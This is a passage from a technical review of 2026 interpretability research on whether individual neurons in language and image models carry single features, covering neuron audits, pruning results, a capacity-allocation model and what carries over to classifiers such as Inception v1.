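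Nick Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the evidence for superposition had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to popularize the idea. Neurons in recent language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. By this count, roughly 90% in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". Cammarata treats these preferences as branches of a single job, though they might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the final result.

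A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the kind of test that Leavitt and Morcos wanted. The researchers specified in advance what would show that neurons are a poor unit of analysis, for instance if no description were precise enough to predict their activity. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the weakest 92.2% of activations in the Qwen model's "expert" blocks, which handle only some of the text, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

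*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A larger model can therefore use a smaller share of its neurons and still need a longer full explanation for each prediction. The reply does not test the 90% estimate, because doing so would require people or models to label the neurons independently.

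In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

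The June 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern in vision models and in language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Neurons that recur in separately trained models were more selective in larger models but made up a smaller share of all neurons. Untrained networks had few matching neurons and showed no such trend, so the method for matching neurons across models does not produce the pattern alone.

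Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. They assume that a network divides its capacity among features so as to maximize

Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), with Σ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

*N* is the number of neurons, κ is a constant, *w*ᵣ is the importance of the feature ranked *r*, and *s*ᵣ is how cleanly a single neuron represents it. Because of the logarithm, improving a poorly represented feature helps more than perfecting a clean one. If importance falls as *r* to the power −β, with β greater than 1, the number of cleanly represented features grows as *N* to the power 1/β, slower than *N*, and the less important features stay mixed together.

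This is hard to reconcile with the claim that about 90% of neurons have one main job, although part of the conflict may come from different definitions of a job. For the vision models, Dravid and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether a neuron's top 20 pictures showed a single coherent feature. A neuron with several related branches might fail that test and still count as having one job in Cammarata's audits.

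### What carries over to image classifiers

The most direct link is Cammarata's work on Inception v1, the source of the cat-and-car example. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this result holds up, much of the mixing in older classifiers came from design flaws rather than a shortage of units.

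Colin and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because people still found directions easier to interpret than units in ResNet50, which has more recent design features than Inception v1. But Cammarata's changes may have gone further, and the two studies judged interpretability differently. Repeating Colin and colleagues' experiment with the retrained Inception would allow a more direct comparison.

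Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. Both kinds of neuron are easy to describe, but their class selectivity indices on ImageNet would barely differ.

The argument that single neurons should be special in language models applies to classifiers too, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. This argument fits the finding that deleting units damages individual classes more than deleting random directions does. The 90% estimate does not apply to these classifiers, even as a rough guide, because it counts positive and negative activations separately and ReLU units have no negative activations.

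Looking at what a unit contributes to the network's output may be more useful than measuring its class selectivity, which depends only on what activates the unit and not on what later layers do with its output. Suppose a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to snow and is most active for ski resorts. If its strongest weight is a negative one to the beach class, its main effect may be to stop the network from mistaking snow for pale sand. Deleting the unit could then reduce accuracy on beaches or snowfields more than on ski resorts, which its selectivity index would not show.
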